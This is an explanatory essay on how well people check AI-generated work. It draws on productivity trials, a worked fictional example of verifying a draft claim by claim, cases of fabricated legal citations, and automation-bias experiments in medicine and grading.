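Suppose 28 out of 100 answers are wrong, and a person reviews the 30 answers for which the tool's confidence was lowest and corrects every error among them. If those 30 include 20 of the wrong answers, 92 of the 100 end up right. If the tool's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, those 30 will include only about 8 of the wrong answers, and about 80 of the 100 will end up right.

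Tools differ widely in how useful their stated confidence is. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases from hospital records. One type of question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and the researchers calculated how many of the least confident answers a human would have to review for the system and reviewer together to be 76% reliable.

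GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves (72.8% and 72.5%), but people needed to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital with 10,000 cases a year would have 960 fewer answers to review if it used Sonnet 5.

Both shares look high for a gain of less than four points. Perfect reviewers could raise average accuracy from 72.5% to 76% by checking a random 13% of the answers and correcting the errors. The shares are higher partly because Chatrath and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval on a fresh set of cases, not just the average, to reach 76%. They also depend on how often the reviewers are assumed to be right, and less accurate reviewers would have to see more cases. A target of 76% still allows almost one answer in four to be wrong, which would be far too many if each error took up ten hours.

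### Where the search model is too simple

The search model allows at most one error per draft. If the checker finds and repairs each error independently, the model can also cover drafts with several errors, with q as the average number of errors per draft. A text of ten claims, each with a 7% chance of being wrong, contains 0.7 errors on average and takes 34 minutes in total. If half the claims are wrong, the text contains five errors and takes 87 minutes, including 50 minutes of repairs. It would be quicker to throw that draft away and do the 30-minute job by hand. So a tool that gets half its answers completely right may come close to breaking even, but one that gets only half its claims right is not worth using for drafts like these.

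The assumption that a checker with enough time will find every error matters even more. Some errors are beyond the checker's knowledge, and others also appear in the source that the checker opens. Suppose one error in five is impossible for the checker to find, however long they spend. If the tool is wrong half the time, at least 10% of drafts will go out with an error, and the total rises from 30 to 88 minutes. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the total rises only from 14 to 19 minutes. In this case, a more accurate tool does make the finished text more accurate, because it makes fewer errors that the checker can't find.

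The model also leaves out false alarms. If a checker wrongly suspects one correct draft in five and spends ten minutes on each false alarm, this adds about two minutes per draft when the tool is rarely wrong. The model also assumes that checkers search equally well all day, although their attention fades.

An organisation can estimate κ and R by timing its own checkers. The cost of an escaped error is usually harder to estimate, so the calculation is worth repeating with a low and a high figure.

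### What happens in real jobs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated the savings on much longer jobs. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, gave AI models 220 tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work. Experts in each occupation then compared the results with a professional's version, with neither labelled. The professionals estimated that the tasks took 404 minutes on average by hand. The experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a result.

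The researchers then worked out what would happen if an expert reviewed the model's version, kept it if it was better than the professional's, and otherwise did the whole job by hand. The average time would be

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

where the win rate is how often the model's version was better. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time, so the average comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand, although GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast. If the expert kept asking for new versions until one was good enough, the work would be 1.39 times as fast. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time, and using it would have made the work slower.

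By the same formula, a model as quick as GPT-5 breaks even when experts keep 28% of its work. If they keep half, they finish 1.28 times as fast as they would without the model. Lijo points out that even a perfect model couldn't let experts finish more than 3.6 times as fast unless they could review its work more quickly. Newer models should win more often than GPT-5 did in 2025, but the limit stays as long as an expert needs 109 minutes to judge each result.

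The formula is pessimistic about GPT-5 in one respect, because it assumes that the expert redoes every losing version from scratch. When other experts graded those versions, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". But the formula also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. The same graders judged about 3% of the losing versions harmful or dangerously wrong, which is just under 2% of everything GPT-5 produced.

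In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 software developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

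The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts and waiting. Conditions were also unfavourable for AI because the developers knew the code well enough to work quickly by hand and their projects had strict standards.

More recent results are better for AI. In a follow-up trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that AI cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect (intervals of −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same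 reason.

People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that aren't worth much, such as building an elaborate dashboard. METR has doubts even about the lower figures, partly because the developers in its first trial overestimated their time savings by about 40 percentage points.

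METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed without AI for tasks they had done with a coding tool. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as the tasks took with the tool. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

People work faster with newer models on some tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The study had no group without AI, and its task was unusually easy to check because a timer shows whether the program has become faster.

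An organisation can run a small trial of its own. It chooses at random which jobs staff do with the tool, times all of them, and has someone audit the finished work without knowing which jobs involved the tool. If the tool saves time but lets more errors through, Lijo suggests calculating

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per job ÷ extra escaped errors per job

The tool is worth using only if it saves more time than is lost to the extra errors that checking misses. For example, if it saves 18 minutes per job and three extra errors get through per hundred jobs, the average time lost to each of those errors must be less than 600 minutes.

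Lijo applies the formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The tool saved 11.5 minutes per consultant but added about 24 wrong answers per hundred, so using it made sense only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes.

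## Checking a text claim by claim

The calculations above measure checking only in minutes, but how the checker uses those minutes matters just as much. Careful rereading will reveal contradictions and some implausible figures, but the checker will find most other errors only by verifying the text claim by claim.

Suppose that the fictional town of Alderwick is deciding whether to run its number 14 bus in the evenings. A council officer asks an AI tool for a background paragraph and gets this one, whose figures and sources are fictional too:

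> The number 14 carried 212,000 passengers in 2025, 6% more than in 2024. The council pays the operator £340,000 a year, or about £1.60 per passenger, under a contract that runs until March 2028. In the county's 2025 survey, most passengers said they would travel more often if there were evening buses. Hartley and Moss (2021), in the *Journal of Rural Mobility*, found that evening services raise passenger numbers by 18%. Running the number 14 until 11 p.m. would cost an extra £60,000 a year.

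Four of the text's eight claims are wrong, and it leaves out the fact that would matter most to the councillors, even though it reads well and is internally consistent.

### Working through the paragraph

The officer starts by splitting the text into claims and numbering them. The second sentence contains three: the yearly payment, the cost per passenger and the end date of the contract. Without this step, the officer could easily confirm the payment and accept the other two claims without checking them.

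Next the officer ranks the claims, because there may not be time to check them all. A claim ranks higher if an error in it would do more harm, or if the tool often gets that kind of claim wrong. Details that follow no pattern, such as who wrote a particular article, rank high, and so do facts that may have changed. Claims that the tool copied from a document the user supplied are usually safer.

The officer therefore puts the Hartley and Moss study first, then the survey, then the payment and the cost per passenger. The £60,000 also matters, but the officer pasted the operator's quote into the prompt, so checking that figure can wait. Last year's passenger numbers could be slightly off without changing anyone's vote.

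The officer then looks for a source for each claim, starting with whoever would hold the record if the claim were true. For an article, that is the journal. The officer doesn't rely on the tool to confirm its own claim, or stop at the link it supplies, which may contain the same mistake. In this example, the *Journal of Rural Mobility* exists, but its 2021 issues contain nothing by Hartley and Moss, and two library databases don't list the article either.

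False references can include real details. The Decoder describes a collection of 2,967 false references that researchers sorted by type. Some have a word or two changed in the title, while others have fabricated author lists or made-up DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles. A checker who finds a real author or journal therefore still has to confirm that the title, authors, journal and year all belong to the same article.

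If the source exists, the officer has to read it to check whether it supports the claim. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a chemistry course in which students ask a chatbot about a food additive, then search for each of its references in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, or on the publisher's site. They record separate verdicts on whether the reference exists and whether it supports the claim, because the chatbot may cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

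Alderwick's survey passes the first test but fails the second. It found that 54% of passengers would like evening buses. But people may like the idea of a late bus without using it, and nobody asked the passengers whether they would travel more often.

The officer also has to look for a later version of the source before accepting a figure, because an outdated figure can match the most obvious source. The original contract gives the payment as £340,000, so anyone who opened it would mark the claim as correct, but a price review raised the payment to £390,000 in April 2026.

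Then the officer recomputes the figures. Dividing £340,000 by 212,000 passengers gives £1.60, so the tool's arithmetic is right, but with the current payment the answer is £1.84. It is easy to correct one number and forget the others that depend on it. Lavinda describes ChatGPT doing this while calculating the yield of a chemical reaction. It eventually identified that a quantity was in the wrong unit, but kept its conclusion about which ingredient would run out first, even though that no longer held at the corrected scale.

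The officer then asks what is missing, which works best with the paragraph out of sight. The officer lists what a councillor would want to know: what the evening buses would cost, how many people would use them, who would pay, and whether the town has tried this before. The paragraph has nothing on the last question. The council's minutes show that the number 14 ran in the evenings for six months in 2023, and that the council stopped the evening buses because they averaged three passengers a trip.

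There is some evidence for making the list first. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that AI reviewers of clinical notes, which usually miss omissions, caught more of them when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The researchers didn't test this on people, but their explanation, that an omission leaves no text to point at, seems to apply to human readers too.

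Finally, the officer records each verdict and the evidence for it:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 212,000 passengers in 2025 | Operator's return for 2025 | Correct | 3 |
| 2. 6% more than in 2024 | Operator's return for 2024: 200,000 | Correct | 2 |
| 3. Council pays £340,000 a year | Price review, April 2026: £390,000 | Out of date | 4 |
| 4. £1.60 per passenger | £390,000 ÷ 212,000 = £1.84 | Wrong | 1 |
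| 5. Contract runs until March 2028 | Contract | Correct | 1 |
| 6. Most would travel more often | Survey: 54% "would like" evening buses | Not supported | 7 |
| 7. Hartley and Moss found an 18% rise | Not in the journal or two databases | Fabricated | 4 |
| 8. Evening buses cost £60,000 | Operator's quote | Correct | 3 |
| Missing: the 2023 trial | Council minutes | Omission | 8 |

Splitting and ranking took another three minutes and writing up the record took four, for a total of 40. The town and the times are fictional, but the proportions between the times are realistic. The fabricated study took four minutes to expose, the misread survey took seven because the officer had to find the wording of the question, and the omission took longest.

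The officer checked the claims in ranked order and had found all four wrong ones after 19 minutes. Checking them in the order they appeared in the text would have found only two by then. In practice, the ranking won't always put the wrong claims near the top.

Forty minutes is a long time to check a paragraph of about 90 words. The officer spent much of it finding documents that anyone writing the paragraph without the tool would also have needed, so at this error rate the officer might as well have collected them first and written from them. With a tool that gets one claim in a hundred wrong, a full check would take nearly as long and would usually find no errors. Such a tool saves time only if the officer can stop partway down the ranked list.

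### Which errors people notice

Researchers who study reading distinguish internal inconsistencies, where a text contradicts itself, from external ones, where it contradicts facts outside the text. A reader with no sources can catch an internal inconsistency by remembering both statements. To catch an external one, the reader has to know the fact already or look it up. Most of the errors in the Alderwick paragraph are external, and they differ in what it takes to expose them:

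| Kind of error | Can reading alone reveal it? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | Yes | Comparing the two statements |
| Wrong calculation | Sometimes, if the result is far out | Redoing it |
| Fabricated reference | Rarely | Looking it up |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Rarely | Reading the relevant passage |
| Stale figure | Rarely | Finding the latest version |
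| Omission | Only if the reader knows what belongs there | A list made beforehand |

*Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (Flores Cruz, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, reports two experiments in which people read AI-generated passages containing internal or external inconsistencies. In the first, some readers believed a person had written the passage, some believed an AI had, and others saw no author's name. This made no significant difference to their catch rate, sensitivity or criterion, so labelling a text as AI-generated may not be enough to make people read it more critically. In an exploratory analysis, readers with better comprehension and working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) found more errors.

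The second experiment varied how fast the words appeared. People who saw 100 words a minute caught more inconsistencies than people who saw 600, but their sensitivity was no higher. They had a lower criterion, like the suspicious checker in the earlier example. An organisation that tells its checkers to slow down may therefore get more false alarms as well as more catches.

Catching an external error without looking it up takes knowledge that even experts may lack. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 educational videos. One video, on cell division, wrongly placed DNA copying in a stage called prophase I; it happens earlier. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough biology to judge it. The AI system the researchers were testing flagged the mistake.

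Part of the study tested whether these experts could also tell when the AI was wrong. They first rated each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI's scores. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by two points or more, leaving 26 usable planted errors. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that any scores had been changed.

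The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the scores that were about right. Treating these as a catch rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of +0.7. The experts were therefore worse at telling correct scores from wrong ones than the trusting checker in the earlier example, and more inclined to accept a score.

Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. With the same false-alarm rate throughout, d′ doubles from about 0.7 to 1.4. But they still missed nearly half of the four-point errors, which turn the lowest possible score into the highest or the reverse. They also caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% against 40%).

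The experts seldom changed their ratings when they disagreed with the AI. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. In this set-up, though, that was often the right response, because the experts had already given their own scores and could leave a good rating alone when they spotted a bad AI score.

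In most offices, by contrast, a draft goes out as it is unless the checker changes it. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors under these conditions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises their experiment, which simulated the online system patients use to write to their doctors. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission.

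The physicians missed two thirds of the bad drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed each bad draft, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the bad drafts without any edits. That is well below the share they missed, so in other cases they must have edited a draft and still left the error in it. The study measured what the physicians sent, and some of them may have noticed a problem and thought it too small to fix. It was also a small simulation with only four errors. Still, these were trained people working in their own field, with more than one draft in five wrong, and they let most of the errors through.

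According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, finding a quarter to a third of each. This is surprising if omissions are so hard to see. Experienced doctors may notice them because they already know what a reply to a patient with a given symptom should contain. A junior employee checking text on an unfamiliar subject lacks that knowledge.

Omissions may also be more common than other errors, at least in medicine. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. If checkers catch omissions as often as other errors, most of the errors left in such notes will be omissions. AI-drafted replies to patients seem to have a similar weakness. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports a Dartmouth-led analysis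 of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context.

### False citations in court

Fabricated references should be the easiest errors to catch, since checking whether a source exists takes little time and no judgement. Court filings are a good test of this because lawyers cite earlier cases to support their arguments, anyone can look those cases up, and the other side has a strong reason to.

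The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited and quoted at least six decisions that don't exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged these citations, the claimant's lawyers defended them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, mainly because they had defended the false cases instead of correcting them promptly.

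Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, started the database in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that such cases appeared two or three times a month before he began and about five times a day by May 2026. The quarterly number has been falling in 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

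Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better models and tools. If he is right, fewer false citations are reaching the people who check, and the checking may be no better than before. He also thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. But the database covers only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so it leaves out false citations that nobody noticed. No one knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI either, so the count can't be turned into an error rate.

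In July 2026, a High Court ruling in London described how the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had cited two cases that do not exist. The CPS was acting for two Romanian courts and opposing two people's appeals against extradition. Its written arguments, dated 3 June 2025, cited *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, which the CPS later said had probably come from an AI tool.

According to the judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026), the CPS lawyer who reviewed the document didn't check it properly. Nine days later, the barrister working for the CPS included the two cases in another document. Nobody noticed the error when another judge allowed the appeals to go ahead. About eight months after the first document, the barrister and the lawyers on the other side each tried to find the cases and couldn't. The error came to light a week before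 the hearing and didn't affect the result.

Looking up a case takes about a minute. In the earlier example, an error in a court filing wasted 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, so a one-minute lookup is worth doing if even one citation in 6,000 is false. AI tools make errors far more often than that. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which even research tools that search a library of real cases gave false information in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lack of time is therefore a poor reason to skip the lookup, and people who skip it must have other reasons.

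A false case can support a true conclusion. The CPS cited its two cases to show that courts still followed *Pilecki v Poland*, a 2008 decision, and Sweeting ruled that *Pilecki* is still binding. A lawyer who already knew this would have found nothing odd in the argument. The reviewing lawyer also doesn't seem to have been careless in general, because managers checked 78 other cases by the same person and found no similar problem.

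A citation can also make a text look as if somebody has already checked it. A careful writer would supply a case name, a year and a court reference, so each new reader may assume that an earlier one looked them up. As more people review the document on this assumption, everyone becomes more confident in it, even if nobody has opened the source.

Some people do check, but they do it by asking the tool again, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. An ordinary web search may now lead to the same mistake. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report about another crown prosecutor who had cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

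The work is also dull, and in some fields checkers almost never find anything. The Decoder reports that a team led by Maxim Topaz examined 97.1 million references in biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and flagged 4,046 as fabricated. These appeared in 2,810 of 2.47 million papers, so a peer reviewer would have had to look up every reference in nearly 900 papers, on average, to find one with a fabricated reference. The rate has risen more than twelvefold since 2023, and Topaz's team wants publishers to automate the lookup. That makes sense, because a program can check that a reference exists, which leaves people more time to check whether it supports the claim.

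A checker can often skip the lookup without anyone knowing. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 study of service workers who didn't check AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors.

After the *Tobosaru* error, the CPS reminded its extradition lawyers of their duty to ensure that submissions are accurate, reviewed its procedures and told the court that the risk of a repeat was low. But the CPS can't tell from a reminder whether anyone followed it. It could instead require a record like the Alderwick officer's, listing each cited case with the database where the lawyer found it and the paragraph that supports the argument. A lawyer who tried to fill in the row for *Vlad v Romania* would have either discovered that the case didn't exist or had to invent the entry.

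## How people respond to wrong AI answers, and whether judging first helps

Many people who check AI answers have nothing to look up, unlike a lawyer who doubts a citation and can find the case. Someone listening to a heart or reading a mammogram has to judge the evidence directly, usually with the AI's answer on the same screen, and that answer can change how they interpret the evidence. One common proposal is to have checkers judge first, recording their own answer before they see the AI's. Experimental support for this is mixed.

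### A failing AI and 40 heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) came close to testing people on a tool that is right half the time. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI, whose answers they had edited by hand to control how often it was wrong. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and only 11 were experienced.

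The participants first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests. They heard the recordings in four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Over the whole session, it was right half the time. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

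A random half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half first listened, classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could listen again and change their minds. Their first answers also show how well people did without the AI's help.

With the AI's advice, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They would have scored 90% in the first block by accepting every answer, but they rejected between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on how many of them caught its one error. In the three later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided first answers. Whether that counts as successful oversight depends on whether the standard is the AI's accuracy or that of the unaided answers. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and each question had only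 two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors in that block.

Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants still rated their trust in the AI at 3.0 out of 5 on average in the last block, down from 3.4 in the first.

People may find it easier to notice single errors than a decline in accuracy. In a different classification task, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 82% of unwarned participants said, when asked, that they had noticed errors. A warning raised this to 93%, but the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong, about 21% and 24%, were not clearly different.

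### Why judging first didn't help

Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that people who judged first would catch more errors. Over the whole session they did no better than the others, and in the last block they did worse, getting 52% right compared with 65% for the others.

The researchers tentatively suggest that this happened because participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the first answers fell from block to block, although the answers stayed about as accurate. It also fell sooner than trust in the AI did.

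Some arithmetic shows how this could happen to a sensible person. Suppose that a listener is right 75% of the time, and that the listener's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements expected in 10 recordings | Who is more likely to be right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as stated) | 2.7 | The AI, by 8 to 1 |
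| 90% | 3.0 | The AI, by 3 to 1 |
| 60% | 4.5 | The listener, by 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 5.0 | The listener, by 3 to 1 |
| 0% | 7.5 | The listener, every time |

A listener who believes the stated 96% should accept the AI's answer whenever they disagree with it. By the second block this is the wrong policy, but the only sign is one or two more disagreements in ten recordings, which could easily be bad luck. Judging first makes each disagreement explicit. To someone who trusts the stated figure, each one looks like a correction from a better listener, so judging first may reduce the confidence it is supposed to protect. People who saw the AI's answer first had not recorded an answer that it could contradict.

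The gap in the last block may also be partly chance. Scores varied widely within each group of 24, and a rough 95% interval for the 13-point difference runs from −2 to +27. The blocks always came in the same order, so time could have affected the results, though tiredness is an unlikely cause because the unaided answers stayed accurate. The last block also combined total AI failure with mismatched sound and picture, so it is unclear which mattered more. A real fault would probably be less consistent than either.

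The stated accuracy of 96% is the most important detail for anyone applying the result. Because that figure was false, this is partly an experiment on people who were misled about a tool's accuracy. An organisation misleads its checkers in much the same way when it quotes a vendor's benchmark for easier work.

### How far wrong answers pull people

Experience reduces the effect of a wrong answer but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

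| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These are large differences, but the study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

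A newer pilot study includes that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases analysed, or 47%. When it missed a cancer, the typical reader caught 39% of these cancers, compared with 71% when reading alone. But when it marked something in a woman without cancer, readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases, up from 21% when reading alone.

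One likely reason for the difference is that readers can examine and dismiss a false mark, but a missed cancer, like an omission in a text, leaves them nothing to question. Eye tracking showed only small changes in how the readers looked at the cancers the AI had missed (0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47), so they may have looked at some of these cancers and decided they weren't cancer.

False AI findings can also mislead readers, especially inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had a false AI finding. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both with and without it.

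A well-written explanation makes untrained people more likely to follow an AI's answer, even when it is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. When a language model explained the AI's answer, people's accuracy rose by 13 points where the AI was right and fell by 21 where it was wrong. When they saw only the answer and the AI's confidence, their accuracy rose by only 9 points and fell by only 15.

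Such help is therefore worth having only if the AI's error rate is low enough. If people reacted in the same way at every error rate, the explained advice would raise their accuracy as long as the AI was wrong less than about 39% of the time. Compared with having no advice, their accuracy would fall by about four points if the AI were wrong half the time and rise by 13 points if it were wrong 1% of the time.

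Wrong suggestions barely changed the accuracy of the 153 primary care doctors in the same study, who had to name skin diseases from photographs. This is limited evidence that they were much more resistant, because their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had few correct answers to lose. Medical students on the same task followed the AI more than the doctors did, which is better evidence that experience protects people.

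Sánchez (2026) reviews this literature in *Augmentation or erosion?* and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or ones with design limits, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. Trials in real clinics have often been favourable. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because researchers studying responses to wrong answers have to supply plenty of them. An experiment in which the AI fails in 47% of cases is therefore a poor guide to a screening service whose AI seldom fails, but a better guide to a tool that is wrong half the time.

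### The machine or the mistake

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

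Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 85% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73%. The adjusted difference, averaged over all six cases, was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). If scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, the wrong recommendations lowered scores on each of the other three by about 28 points.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it wasn't enough. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with flawed recommendations than with good ones, but not whether they did worse than they would have with no advice.

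In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If so, "automation bias" is a poor name for what happened. A doctor who read the same errors in a colleague's notes might have made the same wrong diagnosis, and the trial couldn't rule this out because every recommendation came from ChatGPT. If staff defer to machines in particular, an organisation can try to change how they think about machines. But if they defer to any plausible advice, warnings about AI will do little, and the organisation has to make the errors easier to find.

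Testing this requires keeping the wrong advice the same and changing only its label. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other hospital doctors saw chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. The researchers attributed the advice either to an AI or to a fellow radiologist. Wrong advice misled the doctors under both labels, especially those with less experience of X-rays. This supports the objection, and so does Flores Cruz's earlier finding that readers caught no more inconsistencies in a text when they believed an AI had written it.

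*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with more complicated results. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. They also gave the teachers a list of which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair grade. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposed grade too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to either a colleague or an AI.

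The proposed grade was always three points out. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair one, on average:

| Proposed grade | From a colleague | From an AI | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

The AI label made teachers correct harsh grades less. The difference is 22% of the gap under a colleague's name after adjustment, and 14% before. The label had no detectable effect for lenient grades, though the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable one.

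The AI label mattered much less than the error in the proposed grade. When a harsh grade came from a colleague, the teachers' grades remained 1.4 points from the fair one, and the AI label added another 0.2 or 0.3. Some of the 1.4 points may have nothing to do with the advice, since some teachers may mark more strictly than the list implies and no group graded the exercise without a proposed grade. Still, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be mostly right that people defer to wrong advice in general, and that an AI label sometimes makes them defer a little more.

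Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers saw a harsh AI as a competent one, and that this explains most of the label's effect. This part is less convincing, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, and they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the grade was harsh. The label had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the others are uncertain, but they give no reason to choose checkers for their enthusiasm about technology.

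### When judging first is worth the time

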